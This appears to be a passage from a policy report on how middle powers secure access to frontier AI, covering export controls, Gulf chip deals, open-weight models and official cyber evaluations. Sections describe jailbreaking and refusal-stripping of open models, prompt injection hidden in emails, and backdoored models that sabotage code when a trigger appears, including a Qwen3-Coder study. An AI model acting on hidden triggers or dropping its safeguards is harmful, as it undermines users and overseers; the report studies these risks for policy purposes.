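| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise prices or hold back the full-strength version | An annoying software vendor | Being able to switch models easily | Few companies are at the frontier |
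| Cut volumes when computing power is short | OPEC | Suppliers in several countries, and some domestic compute | Nobody can stockpile AI, and an exporter can plead a shortage |
| End access altogether | Russia | Secure domestic sites for defence, and a fast follower shared with allies | Everyone else loses the best models |

Leicht regards a complete cut-off as an extreme last resort, since it would wreck the exporter's reputation and its companies' business. The US order of June 2026 makes this argument harder to rely on.

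Domestic data centres protect a country less than they seem to. If the developer keeps the weights and stops the service, the host country has chips but no frontier model to run on them. The head of the French cyber agency estimated that France's locally run clouds, which use American technology, could keep going for six to twelve months without updates from the American companies, according to vizierprime, a commentator who writes about dependence on foreign AI. That is long enough for a customer that has prepared to move to another supplier. European law helps a little, because cloud customers have had a legal right to switch since September 2025, and from January 2027 providers may not charge them for leaving.

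An investment stake is probably the weakest part of the deal. Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions in the leading companies after they go public, in return for guarantees of access. But even a large shareholder can't release a company from an export order.

### Who can veto what in Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates has relied on allied providers more than almost any other country. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, under a framework between the two governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, the country's national AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster on that campus. As of October 2026, G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to begin operating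 that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

The Commerce Department first let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). In July 2026, it let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the department cited Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, as well as trade and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

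*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an Italian analysis of the decision, reports that the new status requires G42 to become an American company within nine months. Critics still fear that Chinese customers will end up renting the computing power.

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that binds them to American standards on security, export controls and customer vetting. The agreement is private, so vizierprime's account relies on company statements. According to that account, the Emirati side kept a veto over national-security decisions, similar to the "golden shares" that governments sometimes hold in privatised companies.

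| Decision | Who can block it |
| --- | --- |
| Delivery of new chips | The US government, by withdrawing the licence-free status |
| Who may rent the computing power | The US government, through export rules that G42 and its partners have to apply |
| National-security decisions at G42 | The Emirati government, at least on paper |
| Land, power and construction | The Emirati government |
| Which frontier models are available and what they refuse to do | The developer, and the US government through export controls |

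The UAE's vetoes can block things from happening in the Emirates, but they can't guarantee that a model keeps running or that chips keep arriving. If G42 becomes American, even the golden share may be worth less, because the company will be subject to American law. In return, the UAE gets OpenAI's attention and more advanced chips than almost any country of its size. Jim Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and public services, and that funds in the region were discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion.

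The campus is also in a war zone. The UAE is revising its plans because of the Iran war, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The country got its chips by helping Washington against Iran, and that conflict has made the planned site more dangerous.

Qatar's deal, announced on 23 November, is similar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a ceiling of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, a tenth of what Leicht's coalition would need. American companies will run the data centres that house up to 200,000 of them, and Qatar's national AI company can have the other 100,000. American officials will monitor physical security, remote access and customer vetting. The announced terms permit chip purchases but don't oblige anyone to supply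 a frontier model.

### The American export programme

Washington also wants to sell AI to countries without the UAE's money. Executive Order 14320 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote the full American AI stack, from chips to applications. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates federal financing for the chosen packages, under a notice from the International Trade Administration (2025). Consortia of companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

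In mid-November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, anchored by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the consortia's packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sellers get help from officials in talks with governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. (The administration now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, and has renamed the programme accordingly.) From 30 November, companies could also apply for support on a single deal without offering every layer.

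The programme has a catalogue, but it is too early to judge its sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway, and want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. Many participants in Stanford FSI's June workshop doubted that the US government had the capacity to run a complex export strategy. They thought the government would help most by sharing the investment risk in important places where companies see no natural market. For a buyer, the larger gap is that all the benefits Stan lists go to the seller. Faster export reviews are useful to a ministry in Nairobi or Warsaw, but they don't guarantee that its service will still be available in three years.

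The department that runs the programme has tightened the rules on chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington sees as likely routes for smuggling to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file reports, so Microsoft can equip its data centre in Singapore without the licensing process that a Singaporean firm buying its own chips would face. The rule is officially meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips, but it also encourages these countries to rent compute from American companies instead of owning it.

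### What buyers can bargain with

Buyers with something the United States needs can ask for better terms. Forethought bases its whole plan on this leverage. It thinks the contest with China is close enough that Washington can't risk losing its allies, so those allies should help the United States win and demand continued access to frontier AI in return.

Chip-making equipment and memory, which Leicht's coercion shield also relies on, provide the strongest leverage. But a lithography embargo would take effect slowly. Chipmakers would keep running the machines they already own, at least until they needed spare parts, whereas a provider can cut off a hosted model the same day. An embargo would also hurt ASML and the chipmakers of Taiwan and South Korea, which have done nothing wrong.

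Other countries could bargain with energy or data. Participants in the Stanford workshop gave Brazil's energy and India's data as examples of things the United States wants, but couldn't say what countries without such assets would bargain with.

Forethought points out that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more a developer loses by cutting it off, which helps large buyers. But the country's own loss also grows, probably faster, because its hospitals and banks would have reorganised themselves around AI, while the developer would lose only one customer among many.

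The Stanford memo's warning that leverage may work only once applies to threats as well as embargoes, so a government can't safely test whether its threat works. Several countries could pool their leverage, but Washington could split them up as easily as it could split Leicht's coalition.

Washington might retaliate through trade. The November chip rule lists import restrictions and a lower export status as possible punishments for countries that tolerate smuggling, and the United States could use similar measures against a country that withheld lithography machines. Defence is a more serious worry. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and all of them rely on American protection. Their reliance makes it hard to believe they would carry out the alternative Forethought suggests, which is to sell chips and equipment to China instead.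 Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians will currently discuss. It also suggests that allies might one day demand the means to destroy American data centres if access stopped, which indicates how hard it is to enforce a promise of access by ordinary means.

The UAE got its terms without controlling a chokepoint. Washington cited money and help in a war, and most middle powers can offer something similar, such as investment or military bases. More countries therefore have leverage than the usual focus on ASML suggests. This kind of leverage is also less durable, since a favour in one war may not count for much under the next president.

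### Fewer developers, and a bargain over safety

Relying on allied providers could be safer, though buyers rarely make this argument. Each middle power that imports AI instead of building it means one fewer developer in the race. Forethought warns that a world with more strong countries could see races to develop dangerous technology and to hand power to AI systems that nobody fully controls.

Hosted access also makes misuse easier to detect and stop. A developer that runs its own model can monitor requests from every country, close the account of a user who is trying to design a pathogen, and tighten its filters for users everywhere at once. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

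Central monitoring conflicts with the privacy that buyers most want from local hosting. If a ministry insists on an isolated installation so that no foreigner can read its files, the developer cannot see misuse inside it. This is probably acceptable for a defence ministry with vetted staff. Running a whole country's public access that way would be much riskier, unless the host government did the monitoring itself.

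The Stanford memo describes a possible bargain in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments, such as protecting the weights from theft, keeping the safeguards on and reporting serious incidents. Workshop participants saw three obstacles. Many governments don't trust American promises and would want leverage before relying on one. Countries that have nothing Washington wants may not get an offer. And warnings about catastrophe don't move governments that are more worried about jobs and dependence. When Washington blocked Fable, the main foreign reaction was alarm about an American kill switch, not about what the model could do.

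The terms announced so far cover only part of this bargain. Qatar has committed to guarding chips and vetting customers, which protects American technology from China. These commitments would make it harder to steal a model, but they don't cover how customers use it or how it behaves. A safety bargain would need to cover both and give buyers something in return, such as test results or a say over the safeguards. The Gulf deals at least show that governments will accept detailed foreign inspection when they want the product badly enough.

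### What the buyer gives up

A country that relies on a provider lets the developer decide what the model refuses to do, which sources it treats as reliable and when to retire a version, and the developer can change these decisions after the contract is signed. Chatham House adds that an aligned country may have to accept the superpower's standards and values where they conflict with its own, and may lose access to the rival's technology. Developers also face pressure from their own government, which could change the model a foreign ministry uses without the ministry having any say. Forethought cites the American government's threats against Anthropic after the company insisted that nobody use its models for legal mass surveillance.

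Vizierprime thinks relying on a foreign model is different from buying aircraft or turbines abroad, because a model affects what a government notices and how it reasons. If a finance ministry makes forecasts and a court handles evidence with the same foreign system, that system's defaults become part of how the state makes decisions. This concern is overstated for a ministry that uses AI to draft letters, but fair for one that lets a model decide which tax returns to audit.

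The buyer can't look inside the model to check, so vizierprime recommends that buyers pay for audit rights, account for the cost of leaving in every important contract, keep at least one open model running at home and rehearse the switch. Singapore does some of this. Its state-backed SEA-LION models are meant to help the country understand what it is renting, not to compete with the frontier, although the flagship model is itself an adaptation of a Chinese one. Even a well-rehearsed switch has side effects, since two models will rank the same patients or price the same risks differently. A hospital could change suppliers overnight without closing a ward and still find that the order of its waiting list had changed.

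## The case for open models, and its safety costs

Part of the case for open models is that a government can keep one in reserve in case its American supplier fails. The other part is that open models can do much of a country's AI work, so money spent adapting them goes further than money spent training competing ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) makes this second argument at length. The institute thinks most of AI's value comes from using it well, and it expects any model a government trains from scratch to fall behind the frontier within months.

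Once a ministry has copied an open model's files to its own machines, neither the developer nor the developer's government can take them back. The ministry's engineers can train the model further on national records, run it offline and study why it makes mistakes. The institute thinks this matters most for defence, intelligence and infrastructure agencies, which can retrain and check a system without asking a vendor. An agency that builds its tools around common interfaces can also switch models when a better one appears.

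Open models are usually free to download, but the user pays for chips, power and engineers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would need eight of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold it. A server with eight of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a busy ministry would want several. By comparison, South Korea's contest to train a national model had a budget of about $350 million.

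In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and treats openness as one of its three pillars. His framework has eight layers, including data, models, computing power, energy, education and cybersecurity. An open model supplies one of them, so a country that only downloads a model gains little by this standard. The institute agrees, and says governments need people who can adapt any model more than they need a particular model.

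### Ukraine and Singapore

Ukraine runs much of its state through Diia, an app with over 23 million users and more than 70 services. It has also launched Diia.AI, an assistant that carries out government services as well as answering questions about them. It is building its national language model by further training Gemma, Google's open model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting digital minister who wrote the foreword to the institute's paper, argues that a state has to be able to inspect the AI it uses in defence, health care and government. Ukraine is also assembling public data sets from court documents, teaching materials and wartime archives, which would be well suited to adapting a model.

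Ukraine can keep copies of the model in several places, some of them abroad, and carry on if a missile destroys one data centre. Most countries are not at war and lack this reason to choose an open model. The foreword, a minister's account of the ministry's own policy, explains the choice but gives no test results to show how well the model works. Ukraine also depends on Google for the next Gemma, and Google keeps its better models for paying customers. The Features and Targets essay notes that Gemma 4 lags Gemini 3.1 Pro.

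Singapore put more of its effort into data. Its SEA-LION project, supported by the National Research Foundation, has built one of the largest collections of text in South-East Asian languages. The flagship SEA-LION model is adapted from a Chinese one, but the project owns the collection and can reuse it with whatever base model it chooses next. Data seems the more durable investment, because adapted models date quickly and a good collection of Khmer or Tamil text stays useful.

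### What the weights leave out

Having a model's weights doesn't give a country the right to the next version. Saudi Arabia's Humain built its Arabic models on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and it can't make Meta publish a better base model. A country in this position can improve an old model by training it on new material. This usually adds knowledge and refines the model's output, but it won't produce a frontier model.

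The weights also come without most of the training data. Users therefore can't check whether the developer trained on private records or copyrighted books, find out why the model gives false information about their country, or look for examples that someone planted. They can only test the finished model and correct the faults they find.

Open weights also don't come with the chips needed to run them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three types of Nvidia data-centre chip. A compressed version needed half the memory but still required the kind of hardware that the US government licenses for export.

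The Tony Blair Institute warns that exporters can use open models to sell the products and services that go with them. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. The model is free, but the customer runs it on Huawei's machines and builds its software to suit them.

### How secure the supply is

Chinese developers publish most of the strong open models. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all open and all made by Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Governments have been slower to switch. Most of the national projects that CNAS counted use American base models, above all Meta's Llama. These projects are exposed because Meta kept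 its newer model, Muse Spark, closed. Features and Targets reports that Meta did so partly because the model had crossed the company's internal safety thresholds.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been the most widely adapted Chinese models, also kept the latest two closed as of mid-2026. Developers have a financial reason to do this, because a leading model costs billions of dollars to develop and that money is hard to earn back if the model is given away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, adds that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies can still run copies they have already downloaded, but they could face legal action if they breach the licence.

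Chinese companies still have good reasons to publish their models' weights. American export controls leave them short of chips, so they can't serve the whole world themselves. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst, Chan, who points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model in their own data centres. The Chinese government also wants foreign users. According to the House committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and cheap computing help the developers bear their losses. The committees are hostile to the Chinese government, but other accounts of Chinese policy agree that the state favours open release for now.

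Beijing could withdraw its support for open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders want both and haven't decided how to balance them. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought the rules might change soon.

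In October 2026 the Chinese government drafted export controls on AI technology. According to the House committees, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

Such limits would not affect a government's use of a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but its access to later models is less certain. If Beijing let developers offer their best models abroad only as a hosted service, foreigners would have to rent them on Chinese servers, which is the dependence they chose open models to avoid.

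The US government can also slow the supply of Chinese open models. The US chip rule of 19 November, which tightened sales to several Asian countries and Brazil, is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. With less computing power, Chinese developers will take longer to produce their next open models. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, which those companies often obtain through fake accounts. If the American developers succeed, the open models that other countries rely on will probably improve more slowly.

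The House committees concluded in November that the United States had no open model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, lags its developer's closed models, as Gemma does. Europe's best recent open model is Mistral's Large 4. Nvidia can afford to fund more open models and has a reason to, since free models increase demand for its chips, but Features and Targets predicts that it will hold back to avoid competing with its largest customers.

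A government that wants to avoid Chinese models can therefore choose American or French ones, which are somewhat weaker. It runs little risk of losing the model it has. The larger risk is that good open releases become rarer, leaving it for years with a worse model than attackers and foreign competitors use. At the June workshop that Stanford FSI summarised, participants discussed a "third stack" in which middle powers would build on open models and pool their purchasing. They thought it would be hard to organise, and that Washington might offer members separate deals to break it up.

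### Why safeguards don't survive publication

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs filters and monitoring on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot enforce the filters and monitoring on downloaded copies, because whoever downloads the weights decides what software to run with them. Downloaded copies still have the refusal training, but further training can undo it.

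The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Ukraine is using the same kind of process to adapt Gemma, and nobody has a reliable way to allow one use and prevent the other. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the spread of such models as a sign that safeguards can do little when they depend on the developer staying in control.

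A developer also can't recall a model once it has published the weights. The company behind a hosted model can tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but releasing a safer version of an open model doesn't remove the old one from users' computers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That work might make the model refuse more often, but it can't stop users from removing the refusals.

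Nobody can see what people do with a downloaded model, which is one of the attractions for a ministry but a problem for the police. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, which ran on a DeepSeek model. A determined criminal might have got similar help from a hosted model, but its developer would have had logs to give investigators and an account to close.

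The features that make open models attractive to governments also create these safety risks. Washington could cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic held the weights. An order like that can't stop a country from running an open model, or stop people from running one to cause harm.

### What official tests have found

CAISI has tested Chinese open models since 2025.

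| Model | Date of test | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Best Chinese model at the time, heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the best open model when it came out |
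| Kimi K3, with the UK's institute | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software and networks |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The most capable open model so far for cyber operations |

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most detailed about safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software but stated no bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

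CAISI tested the model as published, without removing its refusals, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. A government choosing a model for its own staff can use these results to learn how the model will behave by default, but they are much less useful for judging what a criminal could do with it.

An attacker can hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document for an AI agent to follow, which is a risk for any ministry planning to let agents handle its correspondence. CAISI tried the best of 31 published attacks in a simulated office, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand them for longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

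To measure skill at attack, CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw, and its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, with the American models' outer filters switched off. Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave GLM-5.2 24% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 32% in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

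The joint test also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry out a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no alarms, so it was easier to attack than a real network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

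GLM-5.3 has since overtaken both. In its September assessment, CAISI judged it the most capable open model to date in cyber operations. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the Japanese and American institutes' findings both give the study's main claim some support.

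*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model came second in late October on a ranking of cyber ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Official tests go out of date quickly, and a ministry that bases a three-year plan on July's figures is planning around models that were overtaken within two months.

CAISI's independence is also open to question. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the programme to sell American AI abroad. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the department, cites press reports that the White House removed two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI was blocked from publishing assessments. This is more worrying for what CAISI leaves out than for what it publishes, because the published work describes its methods and others can repeat the parts that use public tests.

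CAISI's private tests also help foreign governments check developers' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept secret so that developers could not train on it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a similar gap between DeepSeek's claims for V4 Pro and CAISI's private results. A government choosing a model should write a few secret tests based on its own work, because it will probably be disappointed if it relies on the developer's charts.

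### Hidden behaviour

A model can behave safely in every test and still contain a backdoor. Someone involved in training teaches it to behave normally until it meets a particular signal, such as a phrase, a date or an organisation's name, and then to do something else. It might write code with a subtle flaw or leave a name off a list. The user doesn't know the signal, and no test can cover every possible input. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether there is a backdoor, because researchers can only partly work out what the weights in a large model do. Features and Targets calls this an unsolved research problem.

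In an experiment described in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026), code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request mentioned a US defence contractor. The model also systematically wrote weaker code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, which could come from hostility in the training text or have some other unintended cause. Either way, the contractor's code is weaker, and a coding test that didn't mention the customer would have missed the problem.

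Political slant is easier to measure. In its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. It was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Madrid might therefore never notice a problem that a Chinese-speaking official in Singapore would meet every day. Extra training can probably correct much of this slant, because people know what to look for. They don't with backdoors, which are harder to remove as a result.

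A model's origin is also easy to lose track of. The House committees note that people can download, adapt and rename a model, and put it into another product without saying where it came from. A national model built on a foreign base keeps whatever that base learned, even if it has a local name and works perfectly in the local language.

Hosted American models could also have hidden behaviour, and their buyers know even less about what is inside them and have to trust the company, its staff and its government. Users can run an open model on a machine with no outside connection, so that it can't send files anywhere. Its answers could still be harmful, but people can check them where the stakes justify the work. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that the United States should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their risks. The same approach would suit most middle powers.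 For example, a city library could safely use a Chinese model to sort its catalogue, but a defence ministry shouldn't use one to write radar software.

### The replies

Advocates of open models have a strong answer to the safety objection when a government only uses the models. The weights of Gemma and GLM-5.3 are already on thousands of computers. If a health ministry downloads another copy, no criminal gains anything, so the ministry isn't responsible for the harms of release in the way that the developer is. There are two main exceptions. A ministry might strip out a model's refusals for its own security staff and then let that version leak, which would save an attacker a little work. A government's purchases might also keep a careless developer in business.

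Openness also helps outsiders study safety. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's permission. The joint test of Kimi K3, however, took place before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Middle powers can also test open models independently. Japan's institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 two months after the weights came out, and a small country with no influence over OpenAI or Anthropic could have done the same.

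The third reply is that defenders get the same tools. According to the Anthropic study, GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who secure computer systems, although its weak safeguards do significant harm. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But they had that head start because the weights were private. When a model becomes public, attackers and defenders can start using it on the same day, and defenders are slowed by having to get software updates approved.

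The Tony Blair Institute goes further, arguing that openness often makes governments safer overall and noting that open-source software underlies 96% of American civil and military code. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, because engineers can read software line by line but can't read a model that way. Open software became trustworthy partly because thousands of people could find flaws and fix them for everybody. Someone can also publish a corrected version of a model, but people misusing the old one have no reason to switch.

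### When governments pay for new open models

These replies are much weaker when a government pays for a new release, because public money then helps decide what becomes available to everyone. How much this matters depends on how the model compares with those already freely available. A Ukrainian version of Gemma, or a Swiss research model weaker than the free Chinese ones, gives attackers almost nothing new. The same is true of most national models so far.

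The more ambitious plans aim to match or surpass the best open models now available. Features and Targets calls for national laboratories to "extend the open-source frontier", and South Korea's ministry hopes that its new programme will match the leading Chinese open models. Better open models would help local companies more, but they would also be more useful to criminals who had been using weaker ones. Features and Targets acknowledges that governments may decide not to publish models above a certain level of capability, which a successful national laboratory would itself reach.

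According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems, and they would lose it if a publicly funded open model closed the gap. A government could reduce the harm by testing each model before release, which its AI security institute is probably equipped to do, and by leaving out training that mainly improves skill at hacking or biology. Z.ai did the opposite with GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to be good at this kind of work. Models for robot control or translation don't need hacking skills.

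Governments can also fund openness without publishing stronger models. The Tony Blair Institute recommends paying for shared data sets, tests and the upkeep of common software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already funds maintenance of small programs that much of the internet relies on, some of which have a single overworked maintainer. Such funding helps defenders directly, because someone has to fix the flaws that AI models now find so quickly.

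A state that wants control over a model could give the weights to its own hospitals, armed forces and universities, or share them with a few allies, without publishing them. That would protect its users from a foreign cut-off just as well as an open release would. But each of those institutions would have to guard the weights as carefully as a frontier developer does, and few hospitals could do that.

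## Whether access to foreign models can be relied on

A backup model is worth paying for only if a country might lose access to the foreign models it rents. Debate about that risk was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two leading models for 18 days. Some people concluded that no ally can rely on American AI, and others that the problem resolved itself quickly.

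### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, its strongest cyber model, so that they could find flaws in their own software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of them run power, water, health or communications systems, or write software for them. The countries include France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

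On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to chosen partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from both. Officials cited a reported weakness in the safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

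US firms were the first to regain access. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes these partners as trusted US firms. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for the limit. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed without a legal order. In *Previewing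 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this arrangement the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. OpenAI hoped to release the model broadly within weeks.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including the foreign ones, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

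| | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | 1 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's older models | All customers | All customers | All customers | All customers |
| Fable 5 | All customers | Nobody | Nobody | All customers |
| Mythos 5 | Chosen partners | Nobody | Approved US organisations | Approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Not yet released | About 20 approved companies | Wider release planned |

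### Why remote use had not counted as an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once and need no public notice. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

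Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power justifies barring a nurse in Toronto. The firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

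The ban on foreign staff relied on an older legal concept, the "deemed export". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the next room, the law treats this as shipping the technology to France.

It is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything to its ordinary customers. When someone in Paris uses a hosted model, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export unless someone also transferred the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on that advice ever since, and it was still on the department's website at the end of June. Members of Congress also introduced a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Even the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which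 the Trump administration scrapped in 2025, covered a model's weights and not its use.

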